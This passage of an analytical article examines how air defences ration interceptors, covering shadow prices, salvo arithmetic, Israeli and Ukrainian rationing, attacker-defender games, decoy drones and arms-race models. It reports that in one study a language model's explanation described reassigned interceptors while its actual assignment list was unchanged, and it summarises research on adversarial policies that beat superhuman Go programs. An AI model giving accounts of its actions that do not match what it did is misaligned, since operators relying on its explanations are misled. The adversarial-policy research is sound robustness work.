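| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | More than 5 | B and C |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | More than 4 | B and C |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | More than 3 | C |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.05 | More than 1.5 | C |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | More than 0.9 | None |

A threat is worth a first shot only if its expected damage exceeds the shadow price (the damage one more interceptor would prevent) divided by the kill probability. As the stock shrinks from eight interceptors to two, this threshold rises from 0.9 to 4, and the number of threats the defender deliberately lets through rises from zero to two.

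With three interceptors, the best plan is to fire two today and keep one, which leaves expected damage of 9.2 over the two days, compared with 10.6 for firing all three today. But if the second attack never comes, keeping one will have increased the damage with no benefit.

Norkin describes a version of the problem that adds a charge for every interceptor fired, and so do Mammadov and colleagues. Setting the charge at the purchase price balances damage against money, while setting it at the shadow price also allows for later attacks. But the shadow price depends on how long the war will last, which nobody knows, and on how soon new interceptors will arrive. Deliveries are often slow. An Israeli defence source told the business newspaper Calcalist that the interceptors being fired in 2026 had been ordered two or three years earlier.

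### Salvos and second shots

A defender can also save interceptors by checking the result of one shot before firing another. Two interceptors fired together, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill, destroy the threat with probability 0.91. Firing the second only after the first misses gives the same probability but uses 1.3 interceptors on average, because the first misses only 30 per cent of the time. Against ten threats, that saves about seven interceptors.

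If the defender is willing to fire up to *n* times, the average number of shots is

(1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ) / *k*.

Norkin's formula for this average leaves out the cases in which every shot misses. For two shots it gives 1.12, which is too low.

Observing the result of the first attempt takes time. If a ballistic missile travels at two kilometres a second and the defender needs 20 seconds to check the result and get a second interceptor to the missile, the first attempt has to happen 40 kilometres further out. The observation can also be wrong. If the defender mistakes one miss in ten for a kill, the chance that the threat gets through rises from 9 per cent to about 11 per cent.

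When there is no time to check whether the first interceptor hit, firing a salvo is the only way to get a second chance. A salvo can also compensate for interceptors that have become less accurate. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli brigadier general, says in Ynet's *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* that a defender can fire two interceptors at every missile, but that this is difficult when stocks are low. For example, if an interceptor's kill probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, firing two gives a combined probability of 0.91 but uses twice as many interceptors.

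Layered defences provide more chances to observe an attack. Israel's Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and Arrow 2 can also intercept them within it. David's Sling covers medium-range threats, and Iron Dome is the layer below it, as The News International describes. Before firing, a crew in a lower layer may be able to see what the upper layers missed.

### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

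Iron Dome was designed for short-range rockets and artillery shells. Once a rocket's motor has burned out, its path is fairly predictable, so the system can estimate where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, *L* is close to zero and no interceptor is worth firing, however many are in stock. If 70 of 100 rockets are heading for fields, ignoring them saves at least 70 interceptors, or $2.8 million at the lowest price given earlier. A drone can turn at any point along its route, so it is much harder to identify as harmless.

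Ortal calls this selective interception because the decision depends on where the weapon is heading. He contrasts it with discriminatory interception, in which the defender gives priority to an especially dangerous weapon, such as a nuclear missile, wherever it lands. In the formula, *L* depends on both where the weapon is heading and how dangerous it is. According to Ortal, Israel draws its protected zones narrowly around populated or important sites, while the United States has traditionally used much broader ones.

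Israel has long claimed that Iron Dome destroys around 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed such claims after the Gaza fighting of 2012 and estimated that the true rate was far lower. He studied videos of interceptions and argued that many interceptors approached from the side or from behind, where they were unlikely to destroy the warhead. Supporters pointed to the low number of casualties, but this evidence is not conclusive because sirens and shelters also reduce casualties.

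Selective engagement makes success rates harder to interpret, because a rate may or may not include the weapons that the defender left alone. JINSA, a research organisation in Washington, counted 574 Iranian ballistic missiles launched in the war of June 2025. The defenders tried to stop 322 and intercepted 273, which is 85 per cent of the missiles they engaged but only 48 per cent of those launched. These figures cover the whole Israeli and American missile defence, not just Iron Dome.

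JINSA also found that 49 missiles struck meaningful targets, the same number that the defenders engaged and missed. This would fit a defence that had correctly judged the other 252 harmless, although the totals do not prove that these were the same 49 missiles.

On the sixth day of that war, Israeli defence sources said they had intercepted roughly 90 per cent of an estimated 350 to 400 missiles. Taken literally, that means at least 315 interceptions, more than JINSA counted for the entire war. The sources probably meant 90 per cent of the missiles the defenders engaged. The same doubt applies to the Israeli Air Force's claim, reported by Calcalist in 2026, that about 92 per cent of some 440 missiles were intercepted.

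### Rationing in 2025 and 2026

Israel adopted a selective interception policy within the first two days of the June 2025 war to preserve its interceptor stocks for a long campaign, according to Calcalist's *Israel manages missile interception economy amid ongoing Iranian barrages*. Officials called this an "interception economy". A senior defence source said that more missiles might get through if the launches continued, because the military was protecting "red lines" in its use of interceptors.

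Rationing also affects which interceptor the defender uses, because the value of keeping one in reserve differs by type. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told Calcalist that if any of four systems could stop a missile heading for the town of Nahariya, the military would prefer Iron Dome because its interceptors are more readily available.

A difference in shadow price, like one in purchase price, can make a less reliable interceptor the better choice. Suppose an Arrow has a kill probability of 0.9 and a shadow price of 5, while a David's Sling interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7 and a shadow price of 2. Against a threat with expected damage of 10, the Arrow prevents 9 and is worth a net 4. The David's Sling interceptor prevents 7 and is worth a net 5. The Arrow becomes the better choice only when the expected damage exceeds 15. (These numbers are invented, since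 Israel does not publish its own.)

In March 2026, during the next war with Iran, The Jerusalem Post reported that officials were conserving Arrow interceptors by using improved versions of David's Sling, and even Iron Dome, against threats that neither system was originally designed to handle. That month, David's Sling failed to stop missiles over the towns of Dimona and Arad, according to Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*. A defender risks such losses by substituting one interceptor for another, though an Arrow might also have missed.

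How short of interceptors Israel was remains disputed. The news site Semafor cited US officials who said that Israel was running "critically low" on ballistic missile interceptors, but the Israeli military indicated that it was not (The Times of Israel's *IDF indicates that it's not running 'critically low' on missile interceptors*). Drop Site News' *Israeli Missile Interceptors Have Dwindled to "Double Digits"* later reported, citing only one unnamed American official, that fewer than 100 were left just before the ceasefire and that the military had become significantly more selective. Governments have reasons to hide a shortage from an enemy, and officials may have reasons to exaggerate one, so the change in which interceptors Israel fired is better evidence of rationing than these statements.

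The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States and Israel had agreed in advance that American THAAD and ship-based missiles would engage most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. This let Israel keep more of its own interceptors, but it left fewer American ones for use elsewhere, including in a possible conflict with China. Ortal raises the possibility that the Americans have since narrowed the areas they protect, which could explain some of the strikes on infrastructure in the Gulf.

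### How well do newer methods choose?

Palmas used reinforcement learning to train a policy for choosing which drones to engage. After 80 million simulated steps of training, it did better than a hand-written rule. The policy received the drones' positions with some error and often received the wrong label for their explosive power. The simulated sensors identified a medium charge correctly only 40 per cent of the time. The policy's weapons stayed locked on a target 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent under the rule, so they seem to have wasted less time turning from one drone to another.

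Some of the improvement may come from comparing the policy with a weak hand-written rule. The rule adds up a drone's distances to all three protected zones, after dividing each distance by the zone's value times its radius. As Palmas prints the formula, the distance to the least valuable zone counts ten times as much as the distance to the most valuable one, so the rule gives priority mainly to drones near the least valuable zone. Palmas lists a better candidate for comparison among the methods in common use, a rule that picks whichever target reduces expected loss the most, but did not test it. The simulated weapons also never run out of ammunition, so saving it had no benefit during training.

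In November 2025 *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, by two researchers at the German Aerospace Center, tried a large language model instead, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. At each step, a program sent the model the previous assignment, along with distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the defended sites' priorities. The model returned a list matching interceptors to targets. The program checked the list and could switch to a conventional algorithm after repeated errors.

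The study reports one scenario, in which ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that made no evasive manoeuvres. The interceptors stopped all ten targets. Three conventional methods achieved "similar or comparable" results, for which the study gives no figures. With an interceptor for every target and no evasion, the scenario was unlikely to reveal differences between the methods. The model needed one to two seconds per answer, several times longer than Norkin's laptop took for a larger problem.

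A selling point of the method is that nobody has to set numerical weights for distance, urgency and priority. However, the researchers instruct the model to prefer short distances and protect high-priority sites, so they still set the objective, only in words. In the study's example of a possible answer, the explanation describes new assignments for two interceptors, but the list of assignments is identical to the old one. An operator who read only the explanation would misunderstand what the interceptors were doing. The model was small and already more than a year old, and a newer one might do better.

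Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has much stronger comparisons. Between 10 and 16 defending drones protected several sites against 8 to 12 slower intruders, and the defence succeeded only if it stopped every intruder. Allen compared three tactics:

| Tactic | Success against intruders flying directly | Success against evasive intruders |
|---|---|---|
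| Each defender chases the nearest intruder | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A coordinator spreads the defenders over the intruders | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Differential game | 96.6% | 96.8% |

In the differential game, the defenders' computer plans against intruders that are trying their best to escape. It looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Allen ran the coordinated tactic and the differential game on the same 500 random scenarios for each type of intruder. He calculated a 99.9 per cent probability that the game was better than the coordinated tactic against evasive intruders, and 85.8 per cent against those that flew directly.

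Most of the improvement, however, came from coordinating the defenders. Against evasive intruders, spreading the defenders out raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. The differential game added another 2.2 points, or about 11 more successful defences in 500. Chasing the nearest intruder did badly because several defenders could pursue the same one. That tactic still stopped 80 per cent of the intruders, but each attack had around ten, so at least one usually got through.

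The conditions favoured the defence. The defenders always matched or outnumbered the intruders and were faster, and the coordinator knew the position of every defender and intruder. The evasive intruders turned at times chosen before the attack and could not see the defenders, so the game-based tactic has not yet been tested against intruders that respond to the defenders' moves. Allen also gave every intruder the same value.

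None of these three studies includes a later attack for which the defender should save interceptors, so they test only how to use what is available now. Israel also had to decide how many interceptors to save, which is the harder half of the problem.

### Who decides what a site is worth?

All of these methods need somebody to decide how bad each hit would be. The programmer did this in Palmas's simulation, and the commander who owns the defended asset list does it in the American military. Israel's "interception economy" uses a matrix that includes population density where the missile is expected to land, possible casualties, damage to infrastructure, and sites essential to the military or the economy. The matrix is classified, so the public cannot know how it weights expected deaths against damage to an air base.

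Norkin suggests that when sites are hard to compare, the defender can maximise the chance of destroying every attacking weapon. With three interceptors for threats A, B and C, that means sending one to each. The chance of stopping all three is then 34 per cent, but the expected damage is 4.5 instead of 3.1. Leaving out the sites' values is still a decision about them, because a hit by C then counts as just as complete a failure as a hit by A.

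Suppose a commander has one interceptor left and two missiles are approaching, one heading for a power station and the other for a housing block. The commander expects 12 people to die if the block is hit and one if the station is hit. Counting only immediate deaths, the commander would defend the block. But losing the station may also stop heating, water pumps and hospital equipment. If the commander expects the power cut to cause more than 11 further deaths, defending the station would save more lives.

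One argument for protecting the power station is that deaths from a power cut matter just as much when they happen a week later and out of sight. But those deaths are much less certain, which favours protecting the block. Engineers may restore the power and hospitals may have generators, whereas nothing done after a strike can save the people it killed in the block. A commander might also protect the station because it supplies a weapons factory, a different kind of reason that would need its own weight. If the defence values targets only by replacement cost, it will probably choose the station every time, because that measure leaves out the residents.

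A rule that minimises total deaths can still seem unfair when a defender applies it night after night, because the same people keep bearing the risk. If population density raises a site's priority, the defender will repeatedly leave villages unprotected in order to protect cities. Good shelters reduce expected casualties, so a district that has built them may get lower priority than one that has not.

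One remedy is to guarantee everyone a minimum. In Norkin's model, the defender can cap the chance that a particular threat gets through. With a kill probability of 0.7, a cap of 10 per cent requires two interceptors for that threat, and a cap of 5 per cent requires three. Such guarantees use up interceptors that would prevent more damage elsewhere. In the example with threats A, B and C, guaranteeing one interceptor for each raises the expected damage by 1.4 units, or nearly 50 per cent. A government that wants to offer this guarantee must decide on it before the attack, because a crew with seconds to act can only apply the values it already has.

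## How do attackers exploit the defence's choices?

The assignment formula calculates the best use of the interceptors from the expected damage of each threat, treating the attack as fixed. But an attacker who knows how the defender assigns interceptors can plan around the rule, so a rule that is optimal against the expected attack may do badly against the real one.

Suppose a defender has two sites, worth 2 and 1, and one interceptor that never misses. The attacker has one missile. The defender must commit the interceptor to one site before the launch, as with a short-range battery that takes hours to move. The table gives the defender's loss.

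| | Missile hits the richer site | Missile hits the poorer site |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at the richer site | 0 | 1 |
| Interceptor at the poorer site | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the defender expects the attacker to choose between the two sites by tossing a coin. The defender would then lose 0.5 on average by guarding the richer site and 1 by guarding the poorer one, so it should always guard the richer site. An attacker who notices this will strike the poorer site every time, and the defender's loss rises to 1.

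The defender can do better by choosing at random. If he guards the richer site with probability *q*, a strike there costs him 2(1 − *q*) on average, and a strike on the poorer site costs *q*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

2(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 2/3.

The expected loss is then 2/3, whichever site the attacker chooses.

The attacker can reason in the same way. If he strikes the richer site with probability *p*, the defender loses an average of 1 − *p* by guarding that site and 2*p* by guarding the other. These losses are equal when *p* = 1/3. The attacker strikes the poorer site two times out of three because the defender is usually at the richer one. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. For sites worth *V* and *v*, the defender guards the first with probability *V*/(*V* + *v*) and loses *Vv*/(*V* + *v*)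 on average.

The attacker can know that the defender guards the richer site two-thirds of the time, as long as he does not know which site is guarded tonight. Suppose the defender keeps to that proportion by guarding the richer site for two nights and the poorer one every third night. Once the attacker works out the pattern, he always strikes the unguarded site, and the average loss is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 4/3, which is more than the loss of 1 if the interceptor never left the richer site.

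Randomising also has drawbacks. Against an attacker who chooses by coin toss, it loses 2/3 instead of 1/2. It also leaves the richer site undefended one night in three, which a commander would find hard to explain to an inquiry if that site were hit.

If the interceptor can reach both sites, the defender can wait to see where the missile is going and doesn't need to hide its choice. The game is therefore a better model of where to put batteries than of when to fire them. When the attacker can observe the batteries' positions, the defender can plan for the worst case instead. *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) positions missile-defence platforms to minimise the greatest damage an attacker could do.

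### Hiding which silos have a defence

American analysts studied a larger version of this game during the Cold War. A country that wants to retaliate after a nuclear strike needs only some of its missiles to survive. It can therefore use preferential defence, leaving some silos undefended and concentrating its interceptors on others, provided the attacker doesn't know which.

In *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems*, a RAND Corporation study, Strauch (1967) calculated how many more targets survive when the defender hides how interceptors are allocated. In his model every weapon works perfectly, and a target survives if it has at least as many interceptors as warheads aimed at it. Suppose 3,000 warheads attack 1,000 silos, and the defender has 2,000 interceptors. If the attacker can see two interceptors at each silo, he sends three warheads to each and destroys them all. If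 the defender hides the allocation, his best plan is to leave a third of the silos undefended and give each of the others between one and five interceptors at random. On average, 400 silos then survive, because the attacker wastes warheads on undefended silos and sends too few to the most heavily defended ones. With 3,000 interceptors, 250 silos survive if the attacker knows the allocation and about 571 if he does not.

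Strauch also let the defender build false launch sites. The attacker has to strike every site, but the defender has to protect only the real ones. If the defender buys false sites and interceptors in the right proportions, his costs grow roughly with the square root of the number of warheads, so an attack four times as large costs only about twice as much to counter.

An attacker who knows how the defender chose an allocation can exploit it even when the allocation itself is hidden. Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, studied an attacker who cannot see the interceptors but knows how many warheads the defender planned for. From that number he can work out the odds the defender used. The table shows how many of 1,000 silos survive with 3,000 interceptors when the attacker makes the best use of what he knows.

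| Warheads sent | Defender planned for exactly this number | Planned for 3,000 | Planned for 6,000 | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 857 | 857 | 500 | 558 |
| 3,000 | 571 | 571 | 409 | 372 |
| 7,000 | 231 | 0 | 227 | 162 |
| 12,000 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

A defender who plans for 3,000 warheads never puts more than six interceptors at one silo. An attacker with 7,000 warheads can send seven to each and destroy every silo. Planning for 6,000 avoids this but leaves half the silos undefended, so 1,000 warheads are enough to destroy 500 silos.

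The robust plan guarantees at least 65 per cent of what perfect foresight would save, for any attack of between 1,000 and 12,000 warheads. For attacks of 3,000 or 7,000, it does worse than the plan designed for an attack of 6,000. The robust plan makes sense for a defender who has little idea how large the attack will be.

Both studies are calculations that assume perfect weapons and silos of equal value. They also consider only a single attack, so the attacker would have to learn the defender's assumptions from spies or documents. An attacker who sends drones every night can learn those assumptions by trial and error.

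### Decoys among the drones

An attacker can also exploit a defence by giving it false targets. *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (Cunningham, 1989) modelled a missile defence that could not reliably tell decoys from warheads. Ukraine faces the same difficulty with the Gerbera, a Russian drone that imitates the Shahed. Ukrainian military intelligence says the Gerbera is made of plywood and foam and costs a tenth as much as a Shahed, according to Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV*. The Gerbera's main purpose is to overload the defence, as the Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense* reported in November 2024.

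Two series of figures track how many of Russia's drones are decoys. Anokhin (2026) compiled one for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The other appears in *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, a monthly newsletter by the analyst Marcus Welsch that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, co-publishes. Its editions include *Vol. X* (Kyiv Dialogue, 2025) and *Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026).

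| Month | Decoys as a share of drones launched | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 42%; about 40% | Anokhin; Kyiv Dialogue |
| November 2025 | 38%; 38% | Anokhin; Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | 40%; 38% | Anokhin; Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | About 37% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 35% | Welsch |

The share seems to have fallen slowly. The two series agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on Ukrainian official reports. A Ukrainian air force spokesman gave the same split of 60% Shahed drones and 40% decoys in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

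Figures from before September 2025 are much less certain, because officials did not yet publish the approximate number of armed drones. For January to August, Anokhin assumes that 59 per cent were armed every month, so his table can't show a trend for those months. Officials did report how many decoys disappeared. On the night of 6–7 May 2025 and the following morning, Russia launched 187 drones, of which Ukraine shot down 81, and 64 decoys vanished from radar without causing damage (Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025)). Those decoys made up 34 per cent of the launch, but the true share was higher if some of the 81 drones shot down were also decoys.

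The two series also differ on how many drones got through. For December 2025 both count 5,131 launches, but Anokhin reports 886 hits and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports 987 drones not intercepted. The definitions may differ, because a drone can evade the defence and still miss. In April 2026 Welsch counted 722 drones not intercepted but only 595 targets hit, whereas Anokhin treats every drone that didn't hit something as intercepted. Excluding decoys also raises the hit rate. Anokhin's 886 hits are 17 per cent of all the drones launched in December, but 29 per cent of the armed ones.

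None of these tallies includes the interceptors that Ukraine fires at decoys, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 40 per cent of the drones are decoys, about 67 decoys arrive with every 100 armed drones, so a defence that cannot tell them apart needs about 67 per cent more interceptors. If a Shahed costs $35,000 and a Gerbera $3,500, the decoys raise Russia's spending on drones by only about 7 per cent.

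Russia can stop Ukraine from safely ignoring drones that look like Gerberas by arming some of them. Ukrinform reports that Gerberas can carry explosives, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes another decoy and reconnaissance drone that can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. Suppose an armed decoy would do $200,000 of damage on average and shooting one down with interceptor drones costs $6,300. Shooting at decoys is then worthwhile if Russia arms more than about 3 per cent of them. A Patriot missile would cost more than the damage it prevented even if every decoy were armed, so Ukraine can afford to shoot at suspected decoys only because it has cheap interceptors.

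Russia has also made armed drones look more dangerous than they are. Late in 2025 a Shahed appeared with a real R-60, an air-to-air missile that threatens the aircraft hunting the drones. Within four months others were flying with dummy missiles, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister says the dummies are meant to frighten off aircraft and draw the attention of interceptor crews (Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). If the crews give priority to drones with missiles, a dummy can lead them to target an ordinary Shahed first and leave another unopposed.

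### Mixed salvos over Ukraine and Israel

Drones and missiles can be more effective together than apart if the defender has to use the same resources against both. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) summarises a report by Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute. Bronk says Russian strikes now usually begin with hundreds of armed drones and decoys, followed closely by tens of cruise missiles. Ukrainian fighter jets have destroyed well over 2,500 of the drones, but this takes more flying hours than Ukraine can sustain. Bronk recommends keeping the jets for high-priority threats such as cruise missiles, which few cheaper defences can reliably stop. Flying hours therefore have a shadow price, as interceptors do, because hours used against drones are not available for use against missiles.

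In Anokhin's figures, drones in the largest raids had the lowest hit rates, sometimes about 5 per cent, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in some raids of 100 to 200 drones. If large numbers simply overwhelmed the defence, larger raids should have higher hit rates. Some of the difference comes from geography, since raids near the front give the defenders less time. Anokhin also argues that drones in a large raid serve mainly to exhaust the defence so that the missiles get through, an effect that the drones' own hit rate cannot measure. A better test would compare missile interceptions on similar nights with and without drones.

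He also writes that large raids usually contain a lower proportion of armed drones. The raid of 5–6 December fits this pattern, with 300 of 653 drones armed. But on 22–23 December, 400 of 635 were armed, a proportion slightly above the monthly average.

Iran launched a salvo of drones, cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel on 13 April 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* reconstructs the American part of the defence from interviews with participants. The Americans guessed the likely drone routes and put four fighters in each of three corridors. The twelve jets fired all 88 of their missiles within 20 minutes. Iran had routed drones around ground-based radars and, by the end, was sending some through Saudi airspace or out over the Mediterranean and back towards Israel.

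The defence succeeded partly because the drones were slow. A pilot could let some of them pass, intercept those in front, then turn round and catch up with the others. Replacement jets also had time to arrive. The defenders used different interceptors against the ballistic missiles, so the drones could not use up the interceptors needed for the missiles. Israel relied heavily on Iron Dome to stop drones, so the rest of its forces could concentrate on the missiles.

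The two attacks still interfered with the defence in ways that a count of interceptors would not show. Debris from destroyed ballistic missiles fell through the corridors that pilots used to return to base, and some pilots had to manoeuvre sharply to avoid it. Ground crews had to rearm jets in the open during interceptions overhead. The interviews cover a single night and come from the side that won, so they are better evidence of how a mixed salvo strains a defence than of how often such a salvo will succeed.

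An attacker can also change its mix of weapons from one attack to the next. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia launched 15 per cent fewer long-range drones than in June, but 253 cruise missiles, up from 82, and 123 ballistic missiles, up from 94. Ukraine stopped 28 per cent of the ballistic missiles and 68 per cent of the cruise missiles, compared with 89 per cent of cruise missiles in April. The weight of explosives that got through more than doubled in a month. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia prioritised missile production to exploit the shortage of Patriot interceptors. If so, this is a real-world version of striking the unguarded site. Drone launches probably fell because Russian factories were switching to new models.

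### How trained opponents beat Go programs

A defence that learned its policy in training may have weaknesses its designers don't know about. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

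The attacking program won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, not by playing Go well. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and does not detect that the opponent is about to capture it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but the underlying weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

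In the two-site game, the defender who expects a coin toss makes a similar mistake. He prepares well for one kind of opponent but learns little about how he would do against one who has studied him. The same doubt applies to Palmas's simulated defence, which learned from drones that never reacted to it. Low average damage in such a test is not an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do by training against the finished policy. Fixing one discovered weakness would not rule out similar ones.

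The 97 per cent figure from Go does not carry over to air defence. The Go attacker could practise as often as it liked against a program that stayed the same, but a military attacker would rarely have a working copy of the defence to practise against. Unlike a Go player, who sees the whole board, an attacker in a war may not know where the launchers are or how many interceptors they have left. A Go player can also put a stone on almost any empty point, but fuel and speed limit where a drone can go, so some positions that would confuse the defence may be out of reach. Finally, most defences in service follow programmed rules, and an attacker would find the weaknesses of those rules in other ways.

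The attack's success against other programs is more worrying, because it suggests that an attacker might practise on a substitute and then use what he learned against the real system. Whether this would work against a learned air defence depends on how closely the substitute resembles it.

### How much can an attacker find out?

Attackers have to learn from incomplete evidence. When a drone disappears, they may not know whether a missile hit it, jamming sent it off course, or its engine failed. Ukraine tries to preserve this uncertainty by asking the public not to share information about air defence operations, according to *Success rate over 87%*, a report by the news site Censor.NET.

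Attackers also use up weapons in learning where a defence is weak. Suppose a defence stops 90 per cent of drones on one route and 80 per cent on another. An attacker would need to send about 100 drones along each route to be reasonably confident that the second was weaker. At $35,000 per drone, that costs $7 million, and the defender may have moved its defences by then.

This protection is strong against an attacker who strikes once but much weaker against Russia, which launches thousands of drones a month anyway and can learn from them at little extra cost. In late 2023, a Geran appeared with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was reporting the drone's position, so that if the signal stopped, Russian planners could infer a defence was nearby and send later drones around it. By June 2025, almost all Gerans carried a more developed version, according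 to CSIS.

The defender can change too. By the end of winter 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Interceptor crews flew almost 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February (*How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, 2026). The share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped rose from 81 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March, even though Russia was sending more of them. Other things also changed over those months, including the weather and Russia's choice of targets, so the interceptor drones may not explain the whole increase.

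The share was still 90 per cent in June. In July it fell to 86.8 per cent, a drop Welsch attributes mainly to faster drones. Ukraine's new methods had worked for about four months before Russia partly countered them.

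## How does each side's improvement change what the other builds?

Russia built faster drones once Ukraine had learned to stop the slow ones, and Ukraine is now looking for faster interceptors. The best-known mathematical model of this kind of rivalry comes from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English pacifist who also pioneered the mathematics of weather forecasting. Let *x* and *y* be two countries' stocks of arms, usually measured by what they spend. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each one changes:

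d*x*/d*t* = *r*₁*y* − *b*₁*x* + *g*₁

d*y*/d*t* = *r*₂*x* − *b*₂*y* + *g*₂

The reaction term *r* is how strongly a country responds to its rival's arms. The restraint term *b* is how strongly the burden of a country's own arms holds it back from building more. The grievance *g* is whatever would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and it can be negative if the two are friendly.

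If the first country adds one unit of arms for good, the second eventually settles *r*₂/*b*₂ units higher. The first then responds to that increase, so by the end of the round the original unit has produced another *r*₁*r*₂/(*b*₁*b*₂). If this number is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the race dies out. The condition for stability is therefore

*b*₁*b*₂ > *r*₁*r*₂.

Two identical countries, each with a grievance worth $10 billion a year and a restraint term of 0.5, would each settle at $20 billion if neither reacted to the other. With a reaction term of 0.3, each would settle at $50 billion, and with 0.4, at $100 billion. With a reaction term above 0.5, they would never settle.

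Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, comparing France and Russia with Germany and Austria-Hungary. If both sides have the same reaction and restraint terms, the yearly change in their combined spending should form a straight line when plotted against the combined spending. The total rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the four yearly changes fell almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73. In the model that slope is *r* − *b*, so a positive value means a runaway race.

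Four points are weak evidence, though. Any total that grows by a steady percentage above some baseline gives the same straight line, whether the countries are reacting to each other or following separate plans. Later statistical studies of the superpowers often found that a country's own previous budget predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the Soviets built up when the United States did and also when it slowed down, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). In Richardson's terms, Brown thought the Soviet reaction term was close to zero and the grievance was large. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) also disputes the picture of the Cold War as a mindless race.

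The model also treats arms as a single quantity, so it can represent a rival who responds to 100 interceptors by buying 100 more drones, but not one who designs a different drone.

### McNamara's case against a large missile defence

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, applied the idea of action and reaction to defensive weapons in a speech on 18 September 1967. He thought deterrence depended on America's ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack. He wrote in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

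McNamara expected Soviet leaders to want the same assurance. If the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, he expected them to add enough offensive weapons to offset it (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In a classified discussion of a $10 billion system, he estimated that if the United States struck first and the Soviets had not responded to the new defence, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. The Soviets would therefore have to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would then have to expand its defence. McNamara concluded in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the defence would neither lower the risk of a Soviet attack nor meaningfully reduce the damage.

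In the same speech, however, he announced a smaller ABM system against China. Some people supported the small system for diplomatic reasons. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted a RAND expert who called it a card the United States needed for negotiations, and Senator Mike Mansfield hoped it would lead to talks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

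The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology". If every later weapon counts as a reaction, no evidence could refute the theory. McNamara's prediction about a heavy ABM system was more specific, but the United States never built one, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have responded. Still, Arms Control Wonk finds that reactions were especially pronounced in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when missile defences and missiles with several independently aimed warheads were maturing.

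### Nitze's test

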